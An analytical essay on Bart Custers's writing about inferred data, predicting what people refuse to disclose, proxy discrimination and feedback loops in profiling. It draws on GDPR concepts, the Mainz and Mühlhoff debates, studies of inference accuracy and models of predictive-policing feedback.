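# Bart Custers on predicting undisclosed data and on feedback loops in profiling

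## Inferred data and how profiling produces it

Inferred data are data about a person that someone has derived from other data, rather than obtained from that person directly or through a third party. An insurer that estimates a customer's life expectancy holds inferred data, and so does a shop that works out a customer's age from a birth date. Most inferred data come from profiling, the ascribing of characteristics to individuals or groups, usually by automated data analysis.

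Bart Custers is professor of law and data science at Leiden University, where he heads eLaw, a centre for law and digital technologies. He made his two main arguments about inferred data in texts of four pages each. *Predicting Data that People Refuse to Disclose* (2012), a magazine article, describes how data mining can fill in what people have chosen not to tell, which weakens their control over information about themselves. In *Profiling as inferred data. Amplifier effects and positive feedback loops* (2018), which he calls a "provocation", Custers proposed that profiles are themselves data, which organisations can reuse as input, at the risk of amplifying any errors they contain. It appeared in Bayamlıoğlu, Baraliuc and colleagues' collection *Being Profiled*.

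### How an algorithm ascribes an attribute

Custers (2013), in *Data Dilemmas in the Information Society*, defined data mining as automated analysis that uses mathematical algorithms to find new patterns and relations in data. He distinguished it from profiling, which attributes characteristics to people, although the two often go together. A psychologist can profile a serial killer without a database, and a company can mine data that have nothing to do with people.

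Data mining also differs from older statistical studies, in which a researcher starts with a hypothesis and checks it against a sample. Data mining software generates hypotheses itself and can test hundreds or thousands of them. Most of the relations it finds are useless, and many have no known cause. Custers often uses the invented example of a finding that people who drive red cars get colon cancer more often than people who drive blue ones. Nobody would have thought to look for that relation, and an insurer could act on it without understanding it.

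Most profiling relies on three techniques, each of which assigns a person an attribute that was not already in their file.

Regression describes data with a mathematical function, in the simplest case a straight line, *y* = *a* + *bx*. Suppose a bank knows the monthly spending (*x*) and income (*y*) of many customers. The algorithm finds the values of *a* and *b* that bring the line as close as possible to these known cases. When a new customer leaves the income box blank, the bank puts that customer's spending into the formula to estimate their income. The spread of the known cases around the line, expressed as a standard error, indicates how far off the estimate may be. The bank can use it to calculate a range with a chosen chance, usually 95 or 99 per cent, of containing the real figure.

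Classification sorts people into predefined classes, such as "repays loans" and "defaults". The algorithm examines past borrowers whose outcomes the bank knows, finds the combinations of attributes that went with each outcome, and uses them to assign a new applicant a class label, which becomes a new attribute of that applicant.

Clustering starts without predefined classes. The algorithm groups people who resemble one another, and the analyst then looks at what the members of each group have in common. The new attributes are membership of the group and the traits typical of it. Custers describes a woman who never travels but lives in a neighbourhood where people travel a lot. The neighbourhood's profile would mark her out as a buyer of travel guides, although nothing in her own record would. That prediction might even be right, since she may want to keep up with her neighbours' conversation.

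A new attribute can come from a person's own data or from data about other people. Custers also distinguishes precise inferences from estimates. Calculating an age from a date of birth is precise and takes one record and some arithmetic. Inferring somebody's intelligence or happiness from their Facebook likes produces an estimate, and it requires data on many other users whose likes and intelligence or happiness the analyst already knows.

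### Four types of personal data

The legal terms used here come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law, applicable since 2018. The data subject is the person to whom data relate, and the data controller is the organisation that decides why and how to process them. Personal data are any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, even if the information is false. If a controller records a man called John as female, the mistaken entry is still personal data about John, as Custers and Vrabec (2024) point out in *Tell me something new*. A controller must have a legal ground for processing, but consent is not always required. It is one of six grounds listed in the regulation, and another is that the controller needs the data to perform a contract with the person. Custers made the same point about consent under the earlier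 law, writing in 2012 that people have a right to consent "in many cases (though not always)". The definition of personal data may still change, because the European Commission has proposed narrowing it. According to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the member states agreed in October 2026 to keep the definition as it is, and the European Parliament had not yet settled its position.

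The GDPR does not explicitly list the kinds of personal data, so Custers and his co-author Helena Vrabec drew up their own list of four types.

Directly obtained data come from the data subject, and include what people type into forms and what cameras, phones, wearables and web trackers pick up, so a person can supply them without noticing. Indirectly obtained data come from someone else, typically a data broker, a company that trades in personal information. Acxiom, one of the largest, claims to hold files on 2.5 billion people, with about 11,000 attributes. Inferred data are new data that a controller derives from data it already has. Categories and profiles are the groups into which a controller sorts people and the traits it attaches to each group.

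Custers and Vrabec use a date of birth to show that whether data is directly obtained, indirectly obtained or inferred depends on how the controller got it, not on its content. When a woman gives her date of birth to controller A, it is directly obtained data for A. When A passes it to controller B, it is indirectly obtained data for B. If either controller uses it to calculate her age, the age is inferred data. If she had told controller A her age herself, the same number would have been directly obtained.

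This rule is clear but slightly awkward, because nobody can tell a value's type by looking at the entry. Two databases may both hold the number 42 for the same woman, one because she typed it in and the other because a program calculated it by subtraction. The difference is lost unless the controllers record where each value came from.

The example is also milder than most inferred data, because an age calculated from a correct birth date is certain and the woman already knew hers. Custers and Vrabec add that some data can only be inferred. People cannot fill in their own life expectancy or risk of a particular disease on a form, because these figures exist only after someone has analysed a large set of other people's records.

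Custers changed how he classified predicted data. In the 2012 article he counted prediction as a new way of collecting data indirectly, alongside buying datasets and linking databases. By 2018 he was defining inferred data as data that the person had provided neither directly nor indirectly, and the 2024 taxonomy builds on that definition. The later definition seems better, because a prediction can produce a claim about someone that nobody had ever made, whereas a broker who sells a file only moves existing data.

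The line between inferred data and profiles is much less clear, and Custers and Vrabec more or less concede this when they write that profiling is also a form of inferring data. They distinguish the two by saying that inferred data are usually single pieces of information, while a profile is an overall label. They illustrate this with four types of user, including "window shoppers" and "town criers", and write that Facebook sorts everybody into them. The news report they cite is about a typology researchers devised, so the example shows what a category looks like but is poor evidence of what Facebook does. A better reason to keep profiles separate is that they are harder to ask about. Someone who suspects that a bank has estimated her income knows what to ask, but she may not know that the bank uses categories, how many there are, or which one she is in.

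### Group profiles and the people in them

A group profile is a set of characteristics of a group. Custers calls a profile distributive when every member of the group has the characteristics. If a bank forms a group of customers with two credit cards, each of them has two credit cards regardless of the grouping. In a non-distributive profile, a characteristic holds for the group on average but may be false of any given member. For example, smokers live fewer years than non-smokers on average, but some smokers reach ninety.

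Custers took these terms from Anton Vedder, now a professor of IT law at KU Leuven. In *KDD* (knowledge discovery in databases), Vedder warned in 1999 of "deindividualization", a tendency to judge and treat people by the characteristics of their group instead of their own. Vedder (2018), in *Why data protection and transparency are not enough when facing social problems*, gives an example in which data mining shows that people who own both a red Opel Corsa and a Jack Russell terrier run a relatively high risk of an incurable disease. Mary, who owns both, is at high risk as a member of the group, but she may be the healthiest person on earth as an individual. Vedder holds that both statements can be true, depending on the perspective of whoever makes them. If Mary sells the car, she may drop out of the high-risk group even though her body hasn't changed.

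Custers and Vrabec suppose that 55 per cent of teenagers are gamers. If a controller knows only that John is a teenager, the probability that he is a gamer is 55 per cent. The controller could write "gamer" in every teenager's file, but then 45 per cent of the entries would be wrong. Or it could write "55 per cent" in every file, which is a fair summary of what it knows but describes no actual teenager, since each one either is a gamer or isn't.

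More careful data mining won't remove errors of this sort. Custers distinguishes the reliability of a profile from the reliability of its use. If a neighbourhood has an unemployment rate of 80 per cent, the figure may be exactly right because somebody counted every resident, but a council that writes to all of them about unemployment benefits will still reach people who have jobs. Splitting the residents into smaller groups, by age or education for instance, could reduce the number of misdirected letters, but the council would need more data about each resident.

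### John's white car

Profiling creates new personal data when a group pattern is applied to an individual. Custers illustrated this in 2012 with another invented finding, that people who drive white cars cause fewer traffic accidents on average. An analyst could get this result from a database with no names in it. The pattern relates to nobody in particular, so data protection law does not apply to it. Custers remarks that controllers may prefer to work with anonymous data for this reason, since group-level patterns are often accurate enough to base decisions on.

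An insurer notices that John drives a white car and concludes that he is likely to be a careful driver. That conclusion is personal data because it relates to an identified person. John may well have told the insurer the colour of his car, but he told it nothing about how carefully he drives, and the anonymous database contained nothing about him. The new data exists only because the insurer combined the colour of his car with the information in the database.

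Vedder reads the law the same way. Even a non-distributive profile can qualify as personal data once somebody applies it to a demonstrable individual. Vedder adds that this step is often not automated, and that a person looks at the results and decides what to do with them. The new personal data about John might therefore arise when an underwriter applies the profile to him, some time after the software has finished.

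John would struggle to find this out. He knows about the data he volunteered, but Custers observes that it is much harder for people to discover that ascribed data exist and what they contain, and that such data may concern things the person never knew, such as a life expectancy or the risk of defaulting on a loan. The insurer may also have grouped John with people he has never met. Here the result is favorable to him and might even lower his premium. If he had driven a red car and the insurer had applied the invented finding about colon cancer, the same two steps would have put a statement about his health in his file.

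The example is clear because the insurer draws an explicit conclusion about one named man. Practice is less clear, and Custers and Vrabec admit that it may be hard to tell when a general pattern starts to apply to an individual and becomes personal data.

### Profiles as knowledge, profiles as data

In most of Custers's writing, a profile is a piece of knowledge. The idea comes from computer science, where researchers describe knowledge discovery in databases as a five-step process: collecting data, preparing them, mining them, interpreting the results and acting on them. Data in this scheme are a set of facts. Custers's encyclopedia entry *Data Mining and Profiling in Big Data* (2018) defines knowledge as a pattern that is interesting and certain enough for a user. A pattern is interesting if it is new to the user, useful for the user's goals and not trivial to compute.

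In the provocation of the same year, Custers suggested viewing a profile as new data, namely inferred data, which can be used in further analysis. Companies treat data as ingredients and the analysis as a recipe, which they prefer to keep secret, and they usually regard the resulting profile as the end product. Once "careful driver" is in John's file, however, it is another column in a table, like the colour of his car. A lender who buys the file can mine both columns along with the rest, and need not know that John reported the colour but an insurer concluded that he was a careful driver.

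This is a fairly modest change of view. The encyclopedia entry shows that Custers had not given up the older account, and the 2012 article already described using predictions to fill blanks in datasets, which in effect treats them as data. The two descriptions also don't really conflict, because if knowledge is whatever a particular user finds interesting and certain enough, one company's knowledge can be another company's raw material. The term "inferred data" was also broader in 2018 than in 2024. It included patterns about whole groups, which may not be personal data and which the later taxonomy classifies under profiles.

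The new description does draw attention to what happens after the first use of a profile, when someone else treats it as a fact in their own analysis. It also matters legally, because the GDPR regulates personal data and, as Custers notes, never mentions inferred data. Whether a profile counts as data about someone therefore affects which rights that person can invoke.

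## Predicting what people refuse to disclose

Some gaps in a dataset are accidental, as when someone overlooks a question. Data mining still works well with such gaps as long as not too much data is missing. The 2012 article deals with gaps that people leave on purpose. People may think their health is none of an insurer's business, or fear what the insurer will conclude from it. Often they care more about who gets the information than whether anyone has it. Custers mentions people who tell their doctor about an illness but not their employer or supermarket, and who discuss their sexual preferences with friends but not with their parents.

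Custers argues that people have some right to leave these gaps, but data mining can fill them anyway, with a small margin of error. A controller that does so overrides the person's decision not to disclose, and she can hardly object to a prediction she doesn't know about.

Custers takes his definition of the right to informational self-determination from the American scholar Alan Westin, who wrote in 1967 of a person's right to determine "when, how, and to what extent information about him is communicated to others". Custers admits that the meaning of a right to privacy is not entirely clear, and that people may refuse disclosure only "to some extent". He concludes that predicting what someone has explicitly refused to disclose "may challenge" informational self-determination.

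Lying on the form may not help either. Custers points out that the same techniques can check existing data. If a prediction differs from what someone entered, the controller may decide that the entry is wrong and replace it.

Consent is a problem because people agree to the collection of one thing and the controller learns another from it. In *Predictive privacy*, the AI ethicist Rainer Mühlhoff cites a US supermarket chain that in 2011 identified pregnant customers from their loyalty card purchases. A customer who accepts such a card probably doesn't know that her shopping can reveal a pregnancy, so it is hard to say that she agreed to reveal one. This part of the argument applies only when the controller relies on consent, since a controller with another legal ground doesn't need it.

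### Redlining and proxies

Custers thinks that keeping sensitive data out of the database fails as a remedy, and he uses an old lending practice to explain why. Some banks used to draw red lines on maps around neighbourhoods where they refused to lend. Redlining is now illegal, but a lender can still score applicants on where they live. If one neighbourhood is predominantly black and another predominantly white, scoring by postcode has much the same effect as scoring by race. The postcode is then a proxy, a permitted or trivial attribute that predicts a protected or withheld one.

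Names work the same way. An employer may not ask applicants about their ethnicity, and applicants need not state it, but their names often reveal it. A profession can also suggest gender, since very few airline pilots are women. Anyone could think of these proxies, but data mining can find many more. Custers cites research from 2008 and 2010 showing that an analysis may discriminate even after ethnicity and gender are deleted from the data.

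Newer evidence for this comes from language models. Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, used 10,000 Twitter posts by 1,000 people who had stated their age, race and other characteristics in a survey. Three models repeatedly chose ten posts to recommend out of a hundred. Even when the models were given only the text of the posts, they over-represented authors aged 65 and above by 3.5 percentage points and under-represented those aged 25 to 34 by 2.7 points. Much of this seems to be because the models tended to choose posts about news and social issues, which made up 49 per cent of what the oldest authors wrote and 15 per cent of what the youngest did. Giving the models each author's characteristics, in addition to the text and the platform's figures for likes and followers, changed little.

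The skews are modest, and the models were recommending posts, not making loan decisions. But the experiment supports Custers on deletion, and it also distinguishes the harm of having a withheld attribute predicted from the harm of unequal treatment through a proxy, which his article treats as one. Nobody asked the models to predict an author's age. A proxy can lead to unequal treatment without such a prediction, so someone may keep an attribute secret and still suffer the disadvantage she hoped to avoid.

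Removing names instead of sensitive attributes doesn't work either, according to Custers, because linking databases can identify people again. In the best-known case, which Mühlhoff recounts, Massachusetts gave researchers the hospital records of about 135,000 state employees and their dependants in the late 1990s, without names, addresses or social security numbers. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found the governor's records by comparing the released data with other data.

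The remaining option is a ban on data mining, which Custers dismisses in one sentence. He says it is unrealistic given the enormous amounts of data in modern society, because it would mean less insight into those data. That is a drawback of a total ban, but it doesn't quite show that one is unrealistic, and it doesn't apply to narrower bans. A legislator could allow data mining but forbid companies to predict, say, sexual orientation. Custers would rather regulate how organisations use data than what they may collect, and a ban on particular predictions would fit that preference fairly well.

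### How accurate the predictions are

The article gives no figures for its "slight margins of error". Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel published the best-known figures a year later in *Private Traits and Attributes Are Predictable from Digital Records of Human Behavior* (2013), a study of the Facebook likes of more than 58,000 volunteers. *A little bird told me your gender* (2021), which Custers co-wrote with Fosch-Villaronga, Poulsen and others, summarises the 2013 results. The model predicted gender with 93 per cent accuracy from about 250 likes, about 70 per cent from five, and about 60 per cent from one. Its accuracy was 88 per cent for homosexuality in men, 75 per cent for homosexuality in women, and 67 per cent for whether someone was single or in a relationship.

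These percentages make the predictions seem more accurate than they are. They measure how often the model can tell which is which when it compares two people, one from each class, such as a gay man and a straight man. Facebook's users aren't paired this way, and when a trait is rare, a model with a high score can still be wrong about most of the people it identifies as having it.

In 2013 a researcher also needed data on thousands of people whose traits were already known, but today a prompt to a language model may be enough. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, gave two models posts by 3,511 users of a debating site who had declared themselves Republicans or Democrats, and by about 2,000 Reddit users. The models guessed the author's party from each text and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers took a majority vote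 over the most confident guesses about each user.

GPT-4o scored 0.685 on the debating site and 0.799 on Reddit when it used only posts on topics other than politics. These are F1 scores, which balance false alarms against missed cases, and random guessing would score 0.5. Posts about religion revealed people's political leanings almost as reliably as posts about politics did, while posts about sport and music revealed much less. The Reddit score probably overstates the method's accuracy, because the researchers chose users whose comments were popular in one of two partisan forums, and such people may be easier to classify than the average voter. But both models date from 2024, and current ones would probably do better.

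Other traits vary just as much in how predictable they are. *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026) reports that even simple classifiers could detect gender and age from Reddit comments, but that personality was harder to detect, with signals that were subtler and more dependent on context. *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025) tested two models that look people up online. Nearly all their accuracy scores were above 50 per cent, which is well above chance but leaves more than a slight margin of error, in tasks with three or four possible answers for age, politics and socioeconomic status.

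All of these studies are also limited as tests of Custers's premise, which concerns people who refuse to disclose a trait. Researchers can only score a prediction against a known answer, so the studies measure accuracy on people who disclosed the trait. People who refuse presumably differ from those who answer, since they had some reason to refuse, so a model trained and tested on people who answered may do worse on people who refused.

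Two surveys that Custers co-authored come closer, because respondents checked a prediction that a company had already made about them. Twitter, now X, infers the gender of users who haven't stated one. In May 2020 Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues asked Twitter users to look up the gender in their account settings, and 19 per cent of the 109 who responded found it wrong. It was wrong for 8 per cent of the straight men and 25 per cent of the gay men. This was a pilot with a small sample recruited on Twitter. It also isn't a clean test of inference, since only 24 per cent were sure they had never given Twitter their gender and 61 per cent didn't know whether they had.

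The later survey is more useful. In *User perceptions of misgendering algorithms*, Fosch-Villaronga, Mut-Piña and colleagues (2025) recruited more than 1,500 users of X and separated out those who said they had not stated a gender. The inferred gender was wrong for 47 of 367 women (13 per cent) and 25 of 355 men (7 per cent), or about one in ten across both groups. It was wrong for 34 of the 86 non-cisgender users (40 per cent), whose gender identity or expression doesn't match their sex at birth.

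So the premise about accuracy holds for most people but fails badly for a minority, including many who have good reason to leave the gender field blank. More data might reduce some of these errors, but it cannot help a non-binary user as long as the only categories are male and female. A simpler solution, proposed in the 2021 paper, is to ask users for their gender and, if they decline, not to infer it without their consent. This amounts to a narrow ban on inferring what users have deliberately withheld.

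### The privacy paradox

Errors of this kind lead to what Custers calls a privacy paradox. (The term more often refers to people who say they value privacy and then give their data away.) If an organisation will make decisions about someone using a prediction that may be less accurate than what she could have told it, she may prefer to supply the truth. She then gives up her secret to get a fairer decision. Custers cites his doctoral dissertation on data mining and group profiling in epidemiology, *The Power of Knowledge* (Custers, 2004), for this idea.

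The number of people who face this choice depends on how common the trait is. Suppose that 50 of an insurer's 1,000 customers have an illness that raises premiums, and that no customer has told the insurer whether they have it. A test that is 90 per cent accurate for both sick and healthy customers flags 45 of the 50 who are sick and 95 of the 950 who are healthy. About a third of the 140 people flagged are ill.

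The 95 healthy people on the list would gain by disclosing if the insurer believed them. The 45 sick people on the list would gain nothing, since disclosure would only confirm the prediction. The five sick people whom the test missed pay the lower premium and would lose by disclosing. The paradox therefore applies to people whom a prediction wrongly disadvantages, but not to those who benefit from a mistake, such as a reckless driver in a white car.

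However, when healthy customers correct the insurer's prediction, they can hurt people who never disclose anything. If all 95 healthy customers on the list send in a doctor's letter, the insurer can work out that the 45 who sent nothing are ill. Custers doesn't make this point, which makes his paradox considerably worse, because a rather inaccurate test becomes very accurate once the people it wrongly flagged prove they are healthy.

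All of this assumes that the customers know about the list. The paradox is hard to reconcile with the point about consent, because people who don't know what a controller has ascribed to them feel no pressure to correct it. For example, by the time of the 2025 paper, X users on a computer had to click through several menus and enter a password to see their inferred gender, and the authors couldn't find it in the mobile app. Many respondents were surprised that X assigned a gender at all.

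Users who do find the entry face the paradox directly. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues observe that correcting an inferred gender means disclosing more about one's gender. A transgender woman who left the field blank because she didn't want X to know her gender can either leave a wrong entry in place or tell X what she had chosen to withhold.

### Mainz's defence of inference

Custers assumes that a prediction can infringe privacy even if the controller holds all the underlying data lawfully. The philosopher Mainz (2022) denies this in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*. He defends what he calls the Inference Principle, that someone who has obtained information legitimately can infer anything from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. He means a moral right, although he thinks the law should probably follow.

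In one of Custers's examples, Jones is proud of his pickup truck and keeps telling his neighbour Tim about it. Tim, a data scientist, trains a model on public data and finds that owners of this type of truck are very likely to vote Republican. He concludes that Jones probably does too. Jones does vote Republican, but he wants to keep that from Tim and does not know that his truck could reveal it.

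Mainz thinks Tim did not violate Jones's privacy. Jones told Tim about the truck, and Tim obtained the rest of the data legitimately. Mainz finds it hard to see how a violation could arise if every step was unobjectionable. He compares this with Robert Nozick's theory of property, on which any distribution of goods is just if it came about by just steps from a just starting point. He adds that if drawing the conclusion were itself a violation, people could violate each other's rights merely by thinking, which most philosophers reject.

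Mainz's main opponents, Benedict Rumbold and James Wilson, hold that people give up their privacy only over information they intend to make public. They imagine Annabel, an actress who posts her DNA online to promote medical research. A researcher deduces from it that she has a rare disorder, which she wanted to keep secret, and tells the newspapers. Mainz replies that their view would burden everybody else too heavily. If Tim knew he couldn't help drawing the conclusion, he would have to put his fingers in his ears whenever Jones mentioned the truck. Annabel's case is also less clear than it looks, because much of what seems wrong in it is that the researcher told the newspapers, and Mainz defends only the deduction.

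Mainz's principle is narrow. It doesn't cover inferences drawn from illegitimately obtained data. He also stipulates that the inference is correct, though he doubts that a false belief would violate privacy either. He accepts that people can use an inference wrongly, for instance to manipulate voters.

Custers's article contains no direct reply. Westin's definition doesn't settle the matter, since it concerns communicating information, and Jones communicated nothing about his vote. Custers can use the point about consent, though. Mainz leaves open what makes it legitimate to obtain information, and concedes in a footnote that it may be illegitimate to ask someone for facts when the asker knows, and they don't, that those facts will reveal something they want to hide. A supermarket that hands out loyalty cards in order to find pregnant customers comes close to this. Mainz might answer that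 many people now know that companies draw inferences from what they share online, and should be more careful. But people can know this without knowing which inferences companies draw, and the respondents who were surprised that X had guessed their gender apparently didn't even know that companies draw inferences.

Custers could also grant the principle. He worries mostly about what happens after the inference, when an insurer or an employer acts on it, and Mainz doesn't defend that. Custers would have to give up the idea that inferring what someone withheld is wrong in itself, which is the article's most distinctive claim but also the one he argues for least.

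### Other people's data

Mühlhoff raises a different problem: a right to control one's own data cannot stop predictions based on other people's data. If a few per cent of Facebook's users state their sexual orientation, that is still millions of people, enough to train a model that estimates the orientation of all the others, including those who deliberately left it out. Users who agree to share their data therefore also affect what the company can predict about those who don't.

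Mühlhoff calls the interest at stake predictive privacy. In his first definition, someone violates it by predicting personal information about people without their knowledge or against their will, in a way that could lead to unequal treatment. Mühlhoff regards every step from a group's statistics to an individual as a bet, and thinks the person is wronged whether or not the prediction is right. In the insurance example, this covers the 95 healthy customers as well as the 45 sick ones, whereas Custers's appeal to self-determination fits best where the insurer has discovered a secret. Mühlhoff's second definition describes predictive privacy as the protection of the community, rather than the individual, against the predictive power of large data processors.

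Mainz considers a similar objection, in which Facebook infers the politics of someone without an account from what her friends have posted. He replies that people make such inferences all the time. Anyone who knows that a woman's friends are all outspoken socialists will draw a conclusion about her, and Mainz sees no difference in principle when Facebook does this to many people at once. Mühlhoff agrees that bank advisers judged customers by stereotypes long before there were algorithms, but he thinks scale is what matters, because a company that can sort millions of people automatically has a power over society that no individual acquaintance has. The two could agree on every fact about Facebook and still disagree, because Mainz is asking whether an inference wrongs a particular person, while Mühlhoff is mostly asking who should be allowed to hold such power.

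Mühlhoff's 2023 claim that only those with access to large collections of data have this predictive power is now out of date. Building a capable language model still takes such a collection, but Lee and colleagues needed only prompts to use two such models, and a suspicious employer could do the same.

Custers's article already contains most of the facts that Mühlhoff relies on, including that predictions can draw on data about the groups people belong to and that the law does not cover anonymous data. But it offers no way to deal with the conflict between one person's choice and another's. If John refuses to say how well he drives, he is exercising his right to informational self-determination. So are the thousands of drivers who let an insurer record their accidents and the colour of their cars. The insurer can use their data to predict what John withheld, and each person's right to control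 their own information gives no reason to prefer his choice or theirs.

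## Reusing inferred data and the feedback loops that can follow

After a company predicts something about a person, it can sell the prediction or use it in its next analysis. Custers (2018), in *Profiling as inferred data*, thinks it reasonable to assume that people in the EU appear in several hundred or even several thousand databases. Many of the entries come from sharing, reuse and data brokers.

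Custers argues that reusing predictions as input can amplify small disturbances, such as an incorrect entry or a flaw in an analysis, as one analysis feeds the next. Biased patterns then become entrenched, inequality increases, and people find it hard to leave the category a profile has put them in. He adds that reuse may lead to self-fulfilling prophecies, and that the effect might be much stronger with inferred data than in ordinary profiling. He makes these points in one paragraph, with one example and no measurements.

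Custers concedes that reuse has advantages. Inferred data can fill gaps in a dataset, and an analyst can check a disputed value by comparing it with a predicted one, so enriched datasets are likely to be more complete and accurate. Filling gaps does make a dataset more complete, but accuracy depends on how good the predictions are and on the data behind them. If a broker calculated a credit score from a wrong income, the score will fit that income rather well, and comparing the two will seem to confirm the mistake.

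### An income that counts twice

Custers gives the example of an insurer that sets premiums using a dataset of customers' self-reported incomes. A data broker adds credit scores, which makes the dataset more valuable. But the scores may already depend on income, in which case income influences the premium twice, directly and through the score.

Custers gives no figures, but it is easy to invent some. Suppose the insurer calculates

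premium = 0.5 × income + 0.5 × score

and the broker calculates

score = 0.8 × income + other factors,

with everything expressed in points. (In reality a higher income and a better score would probably lower the premium, which changes the signs but not the argument.) Somebody records a customer's income 10 points too high. The direct route adds 5 points to the premium. The score is also 8 points too high, and half of that adds another 4. The premium is therefore off by 9 points, although anyone who looked only at the weight on income would have expected 5.

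This happens because the insurer chose its weights without considering how the broker made the score. An insurer that fitted a regression to past claims would normally get different weights. Suppose the cost of claims really follows 0.5 × income + 0.5 × other factors. Since the other factors equal the score minus 0.8 × income, the best-fitting formula is

premium = 0.1 × income + 0.5 × score.

The direct weight on income is now small, because most of the effect of income already comes through the score. A 10-point error moves the premium by 5 points, 1 directly and 4 through the score, just as it would if income counted once. Double counting is therefore mostly a danger when people set the weights separately, such as when an insurer adds a surcharge for poor credit to a tariff that already depends on income.

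The fitted formula, however, makes the premium harder to correct. Suppose the customer notices the mistake and the insurer corrects the income but leaves the broker's score unchanged. Under the hand-set weights, the error in the premium falls from 9 points to 4. Under the fitted weights, it falls only from 5 to 4, because most of the error came from the score. This is arguably a worse problem than the one Custers describes. It is also hard for the customer to fix, since Custers and Vrabec conclude that the right to have personal data corrected does not extend to inferred data.

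### Four effects in one paragraph

Custers uses the word "thus" to move from the insurance example to self-fulfilling prophecies, but the example doesn't contain a self-fulfilling prophecy. His paragraph doesn't distinguish between double counting, the propagation of errors, self-fulfilling prophecies and feedback loops, which can occur separately.

Double counting gives one fact too much weight in a decision, even when that fact, such as an income, is recorded correctly.

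Propagation is the spread of an error into other files and into whatever people infer from them. The wrong income ends up in the credit score, in the premium, and perhaps in the files of a lender who buys both. More decisions are wrong, but the error in each need not be larger than the original. Even with double counting, the 10-point error in income became a 9-point error in the premium.

A self-fulfilling prophecy helps bring about the evidence that seems to confirm it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of research on predictions that affect what they predict, gives the example of a bank whose model rates some customers as likely to default. The bank charges them more interest, which makes them more likely to default. This can happen even if nobody updates the model.

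In a positive feedback loop, the result must also become an input. If the bank retrains its model on defaults that its interest rates helped cause, the model will rate similar customers as even riskier, and the bank will charge them even more. The insurance example becomes a loop only if the premium affects later incomes or scores, which could happen in two ways that Custers doesn't mention. A customer who struggles to pay an inflated premium might miss a loan payment, which would lower her credit score and raise her next premium. Or the broker might buy the insurer's data and use premiums to calculate scores.

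Feedback can also weaken a pattern. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a hospital model that flags a patient as likely to be readmitted. Staff arrange follow-up care and the patient stays well, so the prediction turns out to be wrong. Custers (2021), in *Profiling and Predictions*, gives a similar example in which border police learn that drug traffickers wear white tennis socks under their suits. If the profile works, the police arrest these traffickers, who then stop turning up at the border, and the profile becomes useless. He adds that people change their behaviour to avoid matching a profile. The 2018 argument leaves out this weakening effect, so it offers no way to tell which profiles will become entrenched and which will stop working.

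### How far an error can grow

Even in a positive feedback loop, an error doesn't have to grow forever. Suppose a wrong entry adds an error of *d* in every round, and a share *g* of the total error returns as input in the next round. The total is *d* after one round, *d* + *gd* after two, and *d* + *gd* + *g*²*d* after three. If *g* is between 0 and 1, these sums approach

*d* / (1 − *g*).

With *d* = 10 and *g* = 0.5, the error goes from 10 to 15 to 17.5 and approaches 20. With *g* = 0.8 it approaches 50. With *g* = 1 it rises by 10 every round without limit, and with a larger *g* it rises by more each round.

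The effect also depends on whether the original mistake lasts. If somebody corrects the wrong entry after the first round, only the part that was fed back remains, and at *g* = 0.5 it shrinks from 5 to 2.5 to 1.25. Custers writes about small disturbances in general, but a one-time disturbance keeps growing only if *g* is above 1.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, derives the same formula for models that companies repeatedly retrain on data the models have influenced. In one example, a video platform predicts how long people will watch each video and gives the videos with the highest predictions more prominence, which increases their watch time. If actual watch time is α × quality + β × predicted watch time, retraining settles at α/(1 − β) × quality, provided β is between −1 and 1. At β = 1 there is no stable point. The platform can still control a stronger loop by penalising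 large predictions during training (regularisation). A penalty of δ changes the result to α/(1 + δ − β) × quality, and retraining then settles for any positive β smaller than 1 + δ.

Hardt is optimistic about this, since the platform's influence distorts the numbers but preserves the ranking of the videos by quality. That is only partly reassuring for someone worried about inequality, because the ranking is guaranteed to survive only if feedback is equally strong for everyone. Hardt also analyses a version in which β varies, where the final predictions need not be proportional to quality. On the earlier figures, two customers with the same lasting error of 10 could end up at 20 and 50 if higher premiums damage one customer's finances more than the other's. The formula also does not distinguish quality from a lasting bias in how an organisation records outcomes, and retraining would magnify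 either.

A feedback loop can produce an error where there was none. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports a simulation of a recommender system that started out unbiased. Each positive decision raised the probability of a positive outcome by 20 per cent, and each negative decision lowered it by 20 per cent. The system was repeatedly retrained on these outcomes, and after about 10,000 steps its predictions stabilised at about 0.2 too high for one group and 0.2 too low for another.

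### Police patrols and recorded crime

Custers's best example of a feedback loop is about policing. He sketched it in 2013 and gave a fuller version in 2021, but it isn't in the 2018 chapter. Police concentrate surveillance on neighbourhoods where ethnic minorities live, so their databases fill up with people from those minorities. An analyst who then searches the databases for characteristics of offenders finds that members of these minorities are more likely to offend. Custers calls this "a mere self-fulfilling prophecy". As he describes it, the problem is biased sampling, and the results have not yet been fed back as input. The loop closes when the police use the results to decide where to patrol next. Elsewhere in the 2021 text, he mentions that heat maps of crime often guide patrols.

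Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled a police precinct with one officer and two areas as an urn of red and black balls. Each day, the colour of a ball drawn at random determines which area the officer visits, and the ball goes back into the urn. If the officer discovers a crime, another ball of the same colour is added. No ball is added for an area the officer does not visit, however much crime it has.

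If the crime rates are 10 and 11 per cent, the officer eventually goes only to the area with 11 per cent. If the rates are equal, the long-run split is random, with odds that depend on the balls in the urn at the start, which represent past records. Ensign and colleagues also ran the model with estimates of drug use in Oakland. One neighbourhood should have received 56.7 per cent of the patrols but ended up with all of them. Adding crimes reported by residents reduced the error but didn't remove it, even on the assumption that residents everywhere report crime at its true rate.

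Their remedy is to ignore more of the discovered crimes in areas that the police visit more often. If officers go to one area 90 per cent of the time, the system discards 90 per cent of the crimes they discover there and 10 per cent of those in the other area. With this change, the simulated patrols moved towards the true crime rates. The remedy may fail if officers or residents notice crime more readily in some places than in others.

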